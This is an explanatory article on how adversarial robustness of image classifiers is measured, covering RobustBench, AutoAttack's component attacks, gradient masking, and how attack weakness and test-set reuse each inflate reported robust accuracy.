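# Overfitting to test images and overfitting to an attack in adversarial robustness benchmarks

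## How robust accuracy is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A change too faint for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are changes to a classifier's training or design meant to make it harder to fool. They compare these defenses by robust accuracy, roughly the percentage of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly while under attack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000 and noted that it was often unclear which defenses worked. In response, they created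 a public leaderboard, also named RobustBench, that scores defenses under one common procedure.

The definitions need a little notation. Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its correct label. A classifier $f$ computes one score per class, known as a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. An adversarial example is an altered image $x+\delta$ for which

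$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. The threat model consists of that set together with a statement of what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, who has the full model, weights included.

The most common threat model limits the L-infinity norm of $\delta$, the largest change to any single pixel value: $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may independently change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 in either direction. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the leaderboard uses 4/255.

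True robust accuracy on a set of $n$ images is the share that the classifier gets right under every allowed change:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ on } x_i+\delta \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta \,\big].$$

Nobody can try every $\delta$ that the definition covers, and the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Evaluators therefore run an attack, a procedure that searches for one harmful $\delta$ per image. If the attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the result by running the classifier on the altered image. If it fails, the image may be safe, or the search may have missed an adversarial example. The measured robust accuracy, which is the share of images left unbroken, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it.

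Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one small network on RobustBench, proofs guarantee correct classification of 32.24% of the images under any allowed perturbation, and the network still classifies 32.64% correctly under attack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures. Few entries include a proven lower bound.

### Attacks by gradient, and training against them

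Most attacks treat the search as an optimization problem. A loss function $L(f(x),y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an image. It is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The attacker looks for the allowed change to the image that makes this loss as large as possible, using the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value.

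The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, does this in one step. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels near $x$, the worst allowed change would move every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

Real losses curve, and over a distance of $\varepsilon$ the straight-line guess can be poor. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each one. For the L-infinity limit, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the update as

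$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_k} L(f(x_k),y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection is simple here. Any pixel value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and everything stays between 0 and 1. The search starts from the original image or from a random point in the allowed region, and evaluators often repeat it from several random points. FGSM is the special case of a single step with $\alpha=\varepsilon$, starting from the original image.

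PGD's user must choose the step size, number of steps, number of restarts, and loss function, and a bad choice makes the defense look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss levels off after a few iterations for all but extremely small step sizes, which did no better in the end. A large iteration count is therefore weak evidence of a strong attack. PGD also depends on informative gradients, and some models have gradients that do not lead to adversarial examples even though they exist, which researchers call gradient masking.

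The same search serves to build defenses. Adversarial training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize the loss on attacked images in place of clean ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly, so in practice an attack such as PGD approximates it. Each training step runs the attack on a batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained this way in 2018 classifies 87.14% of unaltered test images correctly and has a measured robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard, compared with 94.78% and zero for a network with ordinary training. Adversarial training thus lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat but improves robustness, and Croce and colleagues observed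 that the best entries on their leaderboards were still variants of it. How well it works depends on the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses that combined adversarial training with another idea were less robust than adversarial training alone, and they traced this to training attacks that did not reliably find adversarial examples.

### AutoAttack

If every research team tunes its own attack, scores are hard to compare. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in the same order and with the same settings for every model.

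The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss (APGD-CE), a version of PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The step begins at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range, so that the search can cross the region quickly. The attack runs for 100 iterations and considers halving the step at preset checkpoints, the first after 22 iterations. It halves the step if the loss rose on fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. After a halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

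The second attack (APGD-T) keeps this machinery and changes the loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness: when a classifier is almost certain of the correct class, with $p_y$ close to 1, the gradient shrinks toward zero, and finite computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's replacement, the targeted difference of logits ratio, is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})},$$

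where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_t$ that of a chosen wrong class, and $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_3}, z_{\pi_4}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The numerator is the lead that the attack has to erase. Because of the denominator, multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, so a classifier cannot gain from inflated confidence alone. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

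The choice of loss considerably affects measured robust accuracy. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models with L-infinity defenses. With the same version of PGD, switching from cross-entropy to the untargeted logit ratio lowered the models' average measured robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.47%.

The third attack is FAB-T, the targeted form of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. It searches for the smallest change that flips the label and succeeds if that change is within $\varepsilon$. The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image, reads the classifier's output scores, keeps a change only if it helps, and stops after 5,000 queries.

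Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts toward the final score only if the model classifies it correctly before any attack and every attack in the sequence fails on it. The documentation of the RobustBench software, also by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a log from a short two-attack version on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 correctly before any attack. APGD-CE broke 19 of the 46, leaving 27. Auto-PGD with the logit ratio then broke one more, leaving 26 and a score of 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same 50 images had given 58%, so it had missed adversarial examples for at least three images.

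Croce and Hein also ran the four components separately, and their results for three CIFAR-10 models show why they wanted attacks of different kinds. The first model is the adversarially trained one by Mądry and colleagues. The second uses a defense by Atzmon and colleagues that controls the network's level sets. The third uses a defense by Xiao and colleagues that sets all but the $k$ largest activations in a layer to zero. The perturbation limit for the second and third models is 0.031, marginally smaller than for the first.

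| Accuracy (%) | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Level-set control | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first model, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same score, and the combined score is slightly lower than any of theirs because they do not all break the same images. The second model would have looked almost invulnerable if tested with the cross-entropy attack alone. On the third, FAB-T did not break a single image, and the attack without gradients broke the most.

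The later attacks in AutoAttack may add a lot of computation and very few successes on most robust models, but they are necessary for a few. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched parts of AutoAttack on and off using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one adversarially trained network, the first attack alone had a success rate of 28.6%, and the first two together had a rate of 32.2%. Adding the other two left the rate at 32.2% but increased the average number of forward and backward passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. On a network whose defense relies on obscured gradients, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

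Researchers design an adaptive attack after a defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how that defense works. For instance, they might write a new loss function or find a way around a component that blocks gradients. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this work cannot be automated. AutoAttack, by contrast, can run overnight on a new model without anyone having read the paper behind it, which makes it convenient but means it is not tailored to the model's defense.

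### What a RobustBench entry reports

A leaderboard entry lists the defense's rank, the title of its paper, its accuracy on unaltered images ("standard accuracy"), its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and its "best known robust accuracy". It also lists the model's architecture, whether training used extra data, whether AutoAttack may be unreliable for the model, and where the paper appeared. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of copying the results reported in the paper, and they accept only certain types of model.

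The "best known" column exists because AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If any other attack, adaptive or not, gets a lower figure, the maintainers record it in that column and rank the entry by it. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% in both robust columns. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operator to that network and scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. But its accuracy fell to 73.10% under a version of Auto-PGD that replaces a hard-to-differentiate component with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The sixteenth entry, a defense built on neural differential equations, falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators also use adversarial examples made on the model it derives from. For most entries the two columns match or differ by a few hundredths of a point, although a match may only mean that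 nobody has tried a tailored attack.

The number of images differs between leaderboards. For CIFAR-10, the example code in the documentation by Croce and colleagues uses the entire test set of 10,000 images. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, too many for such a slow attack, so the maintainers drew 5,000 at random, published their identifiers, and test every ImageNet model on them. Scores for CIFAR-100, a sister collection with a hundred classes, appear to be based on the full test set of 10,000, judging by the scores on RobustBench. One entry has a score of 42.67%, which is impossible with 5,000 images because every score would be a multiple of 0.02%. Two older entries, at 28.42% and 18.95%, exactly match what Croce and Hein measured on the whole test set.

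The benchmark's images are fixed, and its attack is nearly constant. AutoAttack has some randomness in its starting points and in the patches that Square Attack tries, but when Croce and colleagues repeated it with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of the score never exceeded 0.02 percentage points. A defense can overfit to the images if its developers keep whichever version happens to score best on them, or to the attack if its design stops AutoAttack's four searches from finding adversarial examples that exist.

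## Two errors inside one robust accuracy figure

A robust accuracy score comes from one set of images and one attack. Readers want to know how the classifier would do on other images, against any attacker who keeps to the threat model. The score can mislead them on both counts, and a little algebra separates the two errors. Let $M(S,a)$ be the measured robust accuracy on a set of images $S$ under attack $a$. Let $R(S)$ be the true robust accuracy on the same images, and let $R$ be the true robust accuracy over the whole distribution from which the images come. Adding and subtracting $R(S)$ gives

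$$M(S,a)-R \;=\; \big[M(S,a)-R(S)\big] \;+\; \big[R(S)-R\big].$$

The first bracket is the attack gap, which depends on how well the attack searched. The second bracket compares the images in $S$ with images in general and involves no attack.

If the classifier is deterministic and the attack stays within the allowed changes, the attack gap equals the share of images on which the attack missed an existing adversarial example. The gap therefore can't be negative. Running the attack on more images does not remove this error, because misses can only raise the score and so don't cancel out.

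The second bracket can be positive or negative. If the developers finished the model before anyone drew $S$, each image in $S$ has probability $R$ of being one that the model gets right under every allowed change, so over many draws $R(S)$ averages $R$ and the bracket averages zero. The bracket's standard deviation across draws is $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$, or half a percentage point when $R$ is 50% and $S$ has 10,000 images.

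The bracket tends to be positive when a team selects a defense by its $R(S)$. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a defense, each with $R$ equal to 50%, and keeps the one with the highest $R(S)$. If chance affects the ten scores independently, the winner's $R(S)$ will be about 50.8% on average, although the winner is no better than the others. This excess is selection bias.

Developers cannot see $R(S)$, so they choose between versions using $M(S,a)$. A version can score highest because it is more robust, because it happens to suit these images, or because the attack misses more of its adversarial examples. Choosing the highest score can increase both errors at once.

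### Obscurity to an adversary

The attack gap has a close relative in the literature. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, start from the loss $\ell$ of a model $m_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and define its adversarial risk as

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell\big(m_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

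Here $D$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $N_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of permitted inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The supremum is the worst loss anywhere in that set. Replacing it with the loss at the one altered input that a particular adversary $f$ returns, such as PGD with a fixed number of steps, gives a surrogate risk:

$$\hat L(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y\big)\Big].$$

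Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to the adversary $f$:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, true robust accuracy is $1-L$ and measured robust accuracy is $1-\hat L$. Obscurity is then the measured accuracy minus the true accuracy, which is the attack gap over the whole distribution instead of over $S$. Because both risks are expectations over $D$, the definition does not account for the effects of reusing a test set. Uesato and colleagues contrast the surrogate risk, which is biased downwards, with ordinary test loss, which they describe as an unbiased estimate of expected risk. Test loss is unbiased only if the model does not depend on the test images, and selecting a model by its test results makes it depend on them.

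Obscurity cannot be computed exactly either, but a second adversary can put a floor under it. For any other adversary $f'$, the surrogate risk $\hat L(\theta,f')$ is at most $L(\theta)$, so

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)\;\ge\;\hat L(\theta,f')-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

If a new attack lowers a defense's accuracy from 60% to 20%, the old attack left a gap of at least 40 points between measured and true robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues used this reasoning to show large gaps for several published defenses. They call a model transparent if some computationally efficient adversary has a small gap (low obscurity) against it. They advise designers to ask whether the evaluation would find adversarial examples if the model had any, which is often easier to judge in advance than whether the model has them.

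Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the error further. They separate the error from maximizing a substitute loss, such as cross-entropy, from the error of failing to find that loss's maximum. Both can leave an adversarial example undiscovered. A perfect search can fail if the loss is wrong, and they illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs and three classes. Its logits are

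$$z_0=0.2x_0+0.8x_1,\quad z_1=0.9x_0+0.4x_1,\quad z_2=0.3x_0+0.9x_1.$$

Take the input $(-0.5,\,0.4)$ with correct class 0, and let the attacker change each coordinate by up to 0.1. The cross-entropy loss is highest at $(-0.4,\,0.3)$, at about 0.979, but the network still predicts class 0. At $(-0.4,\,0.5)$ the loss is only 0.967, but the network predicts class 2. An attack that tests only the point with the highest loss would miss this misclassification. The loss rises when probability moves from the correct class to any wrong class, but the prediction changes only when one wrong class overtakes the correct one. Xia and colleagues liken obscurity to the search error alone. But with a loss of 0 or 1, obscurity as Uesato and colleagues define it also includes the error from the substitute loss, and so does the attack gap.

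### Two extreme models

Either error can be very large while the other is zero. To see this for the images, imagine a classifier that stores every evaluation image with its label. It returns the stored label for any input within $\varepsilon$ of a stored image, and "airplane" for any other input. Assume the regions around differently labelled images do not overlap.

On CIFAR-10 this assumption is plausible. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the smallest L-infinity distance between images with different labels was 0.212 for two training images and 0.220 for a test image and a training image. Regions of radius 0.031 can overlap only if their centres are within 0.062 of each other. They did not report distances between pairs of test images, so the thought experiment still requires assuming that those are far enough apart.

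The storing classifier has a true robust accuracy of 100% on $S$. Its output is constant within each region, so its gradients are zero there, but there is no adversarial example for an attack to miss. PGD, AutoAttack and any future attack will all return 100%, and the attack gap is zero. Almost no new images fall near a stored image, so the classifier answers "airplane" for nearly all of them and is right about one time in ten, which makes the second bracket of the decomposition about 90 points.

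A real network can come close to this behaviour on its evaluation images. To show that a highly robust classifier for CIFAR-10 could exist, Yang and colleagues trained a standard architecture with access to the test set. It reached 100% ordinary accuracy and 99.99% adversarial accuracy at a limit of 0.031, which would have put it first on a leaderboard that ranked entries only by their scores on those images. Without access to the test images, the same training method reached 40.06% on them under an attack that targets several wrong classes in turn. Yang and colleagues acknowledged the first network's "unfair advantage" and did not offer it as a defense.

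For the opposite case, take a classifier with no robustness at all and hide its gradients. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes a simple way to do it. He places a staircase function in front of an undefended network $g$, so that the full model is $f(x)=g(h(x))$ with

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

With $c=255$, the function rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Ordinary image files already contain only such multiples, so the model's predictions on unaltered images stay the same. But the function is flat between these multiples, so the gradient of the whole model is zero almost everywhere. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

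RobustBench's ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy of zero. With the staircase in front of it, an evaluation using PGD started from the original images would give a robust accuracy of 94.78%, the network's full standard accuracy. The model would still be about as vulnerable as before, because the rounding changes each pixel value by less than 1/255, while an attacker may change it by up to 8/255. An evaluator could test a million new images from the same distribution and get nearly the same score, which would be a very precise estimate of how often PGD fails.

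A different search method can reveal that the model is still vulnerable. The attacker can ignore the staircase when computing gradients, or use an attack such as Square Attack, which compares the model's outputs after changes large enough to cross several steps. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes another method in a similar thought experiment, where a classifier is changed to return only its most likely label, without probabilities. Small changes to the input then usually leave the output the same, so the gradient vanishes, but the classifier still misclassifies every input it got wrong before. The attacker trains a smooth substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the original classifier, which they often fool.

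### Changing the images and the attack separately

Most defenses are less extreme, and an evaluator cannot tell from one score which error they have. The evaluator can learn more by changing the images and the attack separately. The scores in the following table are invented. The developers of defenses P and Q could tune against both the old images and the old attack. The new images were collected by repeating the original process. Nobody tuned the reference model on the old images.

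| Measured robust accuracy (%) | Old images, old attack | Old images, new attack | New images, old attack | New images, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense P | 62 | 61 | 55 | 54 |
| Defense Q | 62 | 15 | 61 | 14 |
| Reference model | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 |

P and Q both score 12 points above the reference on the original images and attack. With new images and a new attack, P scores 6 points above the reference and Q scores 34 points below it.

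Q's problem is its attack gap. On the old images, the new attack lowers Q's score by 47 points, so the old attack missed adversarial examples for at least 47% of them. Anyone can check these examples by running Q on the altered images, and the gap needs no correction for image difficulty because both attacks used the same images. The reference model loses only one point to the new attack, which suggests that the old attack works tolerably on other models and fails on something particular to Q. Testing Q on new images with the old attack would have revealed almost none of this problem, since Q still scores 61% there.

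P has the opposite pattern. It loses one point to the new attack and seven to the new images. Those seven points are not all selection bias, because the new images may be harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, faced this problem when they built new test sets for ordinary accuracy. Writing $L_S$ for a model's error rate on the old set, $L_{S'}$ for its error rate on the new one, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for its error rates over the two underlying distributions, they split the difference as

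$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The term $L_S-L_D$ is their adaptivity gap. It corresponds to $R(S)-R$ with the sign reversed, because they count errors instead of correct answers. The term $L_D-L_{D'}$ is the distribution gap, the systematic difference in difficulty between the two collections. The last term is sampling error, since nobody had used the new images to build a model. The formula has no attack gap because evaluators can check ordinary accuracy by running the model once on each image.

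Recht and colleagues note that with one model, it is unclear how to separate adaptation to the old images from a change in difficulty, so they compared many models. The reference model in the table helps separate the two here. Its developers never selected on the old images, so its one-point loss must come from harder images or chance. If the new images are equally hard for P, one of the seven points P lost has the same explanation, and about six are due to selection bias. Q also loses one point, so its score shows no sign of selection bias.

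The subtraction is reliable only if the new images are equally hard for both models. Recht and colleagues found that models with higher ordinary accuracy lost less on the new images, even where selection was an unlikely explanation. A better design would use several reference models, some scoring above P and some below. A small new set also adds random error, which is largest for scores near 50%, where robust accuracies often fall. On the 2,000 images in Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 set, such a score has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The reference's one-point loss could therefore easily be due to chance. With 10,000 old images and 2,000 new ones, the six-point estimate for P would have a standard deviation of up to about 1.7 points if chance affected the two models independently.

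The scores on new images under the new attack provide a further check on whether the attack gap depends on the images. In the invented scores, the new attack lowers each model's score by as much on the new images as on the old ones, so the gap does not appear to depend on them. If P had instead scored 62, 55, 55 and 54 across the table, the new attack would lower its score by seven points on the old images and one point on the new ones. That pattern would suggest that P's developers had selected a version whose adversarial examples the old attack happened to miss on the old images. Selection would then have inflated the attack gap, with little or no effect on true robust accuracy.

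Croce and colleagues made one of these changes with real models. They kept the threat model the same and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues' new test set, and on two other variants of CIFAR-10. The models remained robust, and their scores correlated highly with those on CIFAR-10. This is some evidence that the leaderboard order does not depend on the particular test images, but a defense like Q would also have kept its high score.

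No version of the table can show that the new attack is strong enough. P's 54% is still an upper bound, and if both attacks have the same weakness, P's true robust accuracy could be near zero and its row would look the same. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) gives an example of a better attack that was still too weak. One defense scored 32.32% under the PGD attack in its original evaluation, 8.16% under Auto-PGD, and 0.71% under the FAB attack. An evaluator who stopped at Auto-PGD would have found an attack gap of 24 points and might have credited the defense with a little remaining robustness.

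### A new attack and a new threat model

All of this assumes that the old and new attacks are subject to the same limits. True robust accuracy, $R$, depends on $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes. Raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 gives the attacker more options, so $R$ can only fall or stay the same. If P scored 25% at the larger limit, that figure could be accurate without contradicting the 62% at the smaller one. The difference between them is neither an attack gap nor selection bias.

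For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, say that attack papers should test a defense under its stated threat model. In their example, a defense is claimed to resist changes with an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) of at most 1.5. Finding adversarial examples with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 is useful for judging the system's practical value, but it "is not a break of the defense" unless the examples also meet the L2 limit. Small discrepancies also matter, because an image with a pixel changed by 8/255, about 0.0314, lies just outside a limit of 0.031.

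An adaptive attack that stays within $\Delta$ does not change a white-box threat model, because the attacker already has full knowledge of the defense. If the attack succeeds, it reveals an attack gap. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for a threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defense. They do allow a defense to keep some information secret, such as new random numbers for each input, as long as the attacker knows how the defense draws them.

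Xia and colleagues start from the set of all images that look almost the same as the original to a person, including slightly rotated or shifted copies that a pixel limit excludes. They count the difference between robustness over that set and robustness within the limit as another evaluation error, and argue that it deserves serious attention because real attackers need not respect the limit. A defense with no attack gap and no selection bias can still be easy to fool with a small rotation. Its score would be accurate for attacks within the limit, but the limit would poorly describe the attacks that matter in practice.

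## Selection on reused evaluation images

When a team keeps the highest-scoring of several versions of a defense, the winning score tends to overstate that version's true robust accuracy, because luck helped it win. The size of this bias depends on the standard error of a score. For a model with a true robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. If a team tries 100 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the winner's score will therefore be on average about 1.25 points too high on 10,000 images and about 4 points too high on 1,000.

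The bias grows slowly with the number of versions tried. On 10,000 images, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by an average of 1.25 points with 100 versions and 1.9 points with 10,000. The bias is more sensitive to the number of images. On the 5,000 images of the ImageNet leaderboard, the best of 100 versions would score about 1.8 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, which reduces the bias because a version that is much better than the others can score highest without luck.

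### When earlier scores guide later choices

These figures assume that the team fixed its list of versions before seeing any scores. In that case, the largest error in the scores of $k$ models on $n$ images is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, a standard result given in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). But developers usually look at the scores before deciding what to try next, and in the worst case the error then grows much faster, on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

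In an artificial example, a test has 10,000 images and two equally common labels, and a developer submits 1,000 classifiers that label images at random. Whenever one scores below 50%, the developer reverses all its answers. The classifiers now score about 50.4% on average, purely by chance. The developer then combines them all by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages on these particular images, so the combined classifier scores about 60%. On new images it would score 50%. Keeping the best of the original 1,000 classifiers would have produced a score of only 51.6%.

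The general bound comes from counting the classifiers that a developer might submit. A score on $n$ images can take $n+1$ values, so a developer with a fixed rule for responding to scores could arrive at up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different classifiers by round $k$. Replacing $k$ with this number in the bound for a fixed list gives an error of about $\sqrt{k\log(n)/n}$. With 10,000 images, there are up to about $10^{36}$ possible classifiers by the tenth round.

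Limiting what developers can learn from each score reduces overfitting to reused images. Dwork and colleagues proposed adding noise to the scores, which, according to Mania and colleagues, permits quadratically more evaluations in the worst case. The error then grows roughly as $\sqrt{\sqrt{k}/n}$ for $k$ evaluations on $n$ images. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

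The same counting argument shows why the Ladder helps. If the margin is $\eta$ and the leaderboard rounds scores to multiples of $\eta$, the best score can improve at most $1/\eta$ times, however many models the developer submits. That leaves about $(k/\eta)^{1/\eta}$ possible histories and an error of about $\sqrt{\log(k/\eta)/(\eta n)}$, plus up to $\eta$ from the rounding. Choosing the margin to balance these two errors gives a total error on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The number of submissions again matters only through its logarithm, although the error shrinks more slowly as the organizers add images. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

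### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues studied how years of ordinary research had affected two benchmarks, an effect that worst-case bounds do not measure. They repeated the procedures that had produced the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set.

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under about 75,000 keywords. To build a new test set, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords for each class. The most common keyword for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One team member picked about 9,000 candidates from the unused images, as students had done for the original dataset, and another reviewed them, as the original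 researchers had done. The team then sampled about 2,000 images with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10 and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifiers on the new images until the set was complete.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues returned to the photo-hosting site Flickr and collected pictures that users had uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture. The researchers also included original validation images in the grids to estimate how often workers selected them. They then sampled ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, with a distribution of selection rates similar to that of the original images.

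Every model lost accuracy on the new images, between 3 and 15 points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet. Rankings barely changed, as these examples show:

| Benchmark and model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
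| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the relation between old and new accuracy well, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, so each point that a model gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones. Selection on the old images should have produced a slope below 1, because developers of later models had seen more test scores and their models should therefore have lost the most accuracy on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from a difference in difficulty between the old and new images.

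A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images can produce it on their own. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and every classifier has a skill $s$. The classifier's accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ should fall by the same amount for every classifier. On CIFAR-10 it nearly does. It falls by 0.45 for the best network, 0.47 for the ResNet and 0.45 for the random features, although their losses in percentage points are very different. The best network shows no extra loss for selection to explain. On ImageNet, the fall is 0.36 for the best network and 0.31 for AlexNet. If the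 best network's fall had been as small as AlexNet's, it would have scored about 1.5 points higher on the new images. Selection could be responsible for those 1.5 points, but so could a difference in how varied the images are.

A difference in difficulty can easily be this large. Recht and colleagues built three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only the rule for choosing among pictures that workers had judged. When they took the ten pictures per class that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original validation set. When they sampled from pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower. On the set that came closest to the original selection rates, it was 11.8 points lower.

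The comparison by Recht and colleagues cannot rule out selection that inflates every model's score by about the same amount. If reusing the test set had raised all scores by two points, the rankings and the slope would be the same. They acknowledge this and note that checking it would probably require new images from exactly the original distribution.

### Why reuse did so little damage

Mania and colleagues explain the mild results by the similarity of the models. For each pair of 66 ImageNet classifiers, they measured how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. The average was 85%, compared with 62% for models of the same accuracy that erred independently. All 66 classifiers were right about 27.8% of the images and wrong about 4.7%. When models are similar, a set of images that happens to favor one mostly favors the others too, so selecting the model with the highest score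 inflates that score less.

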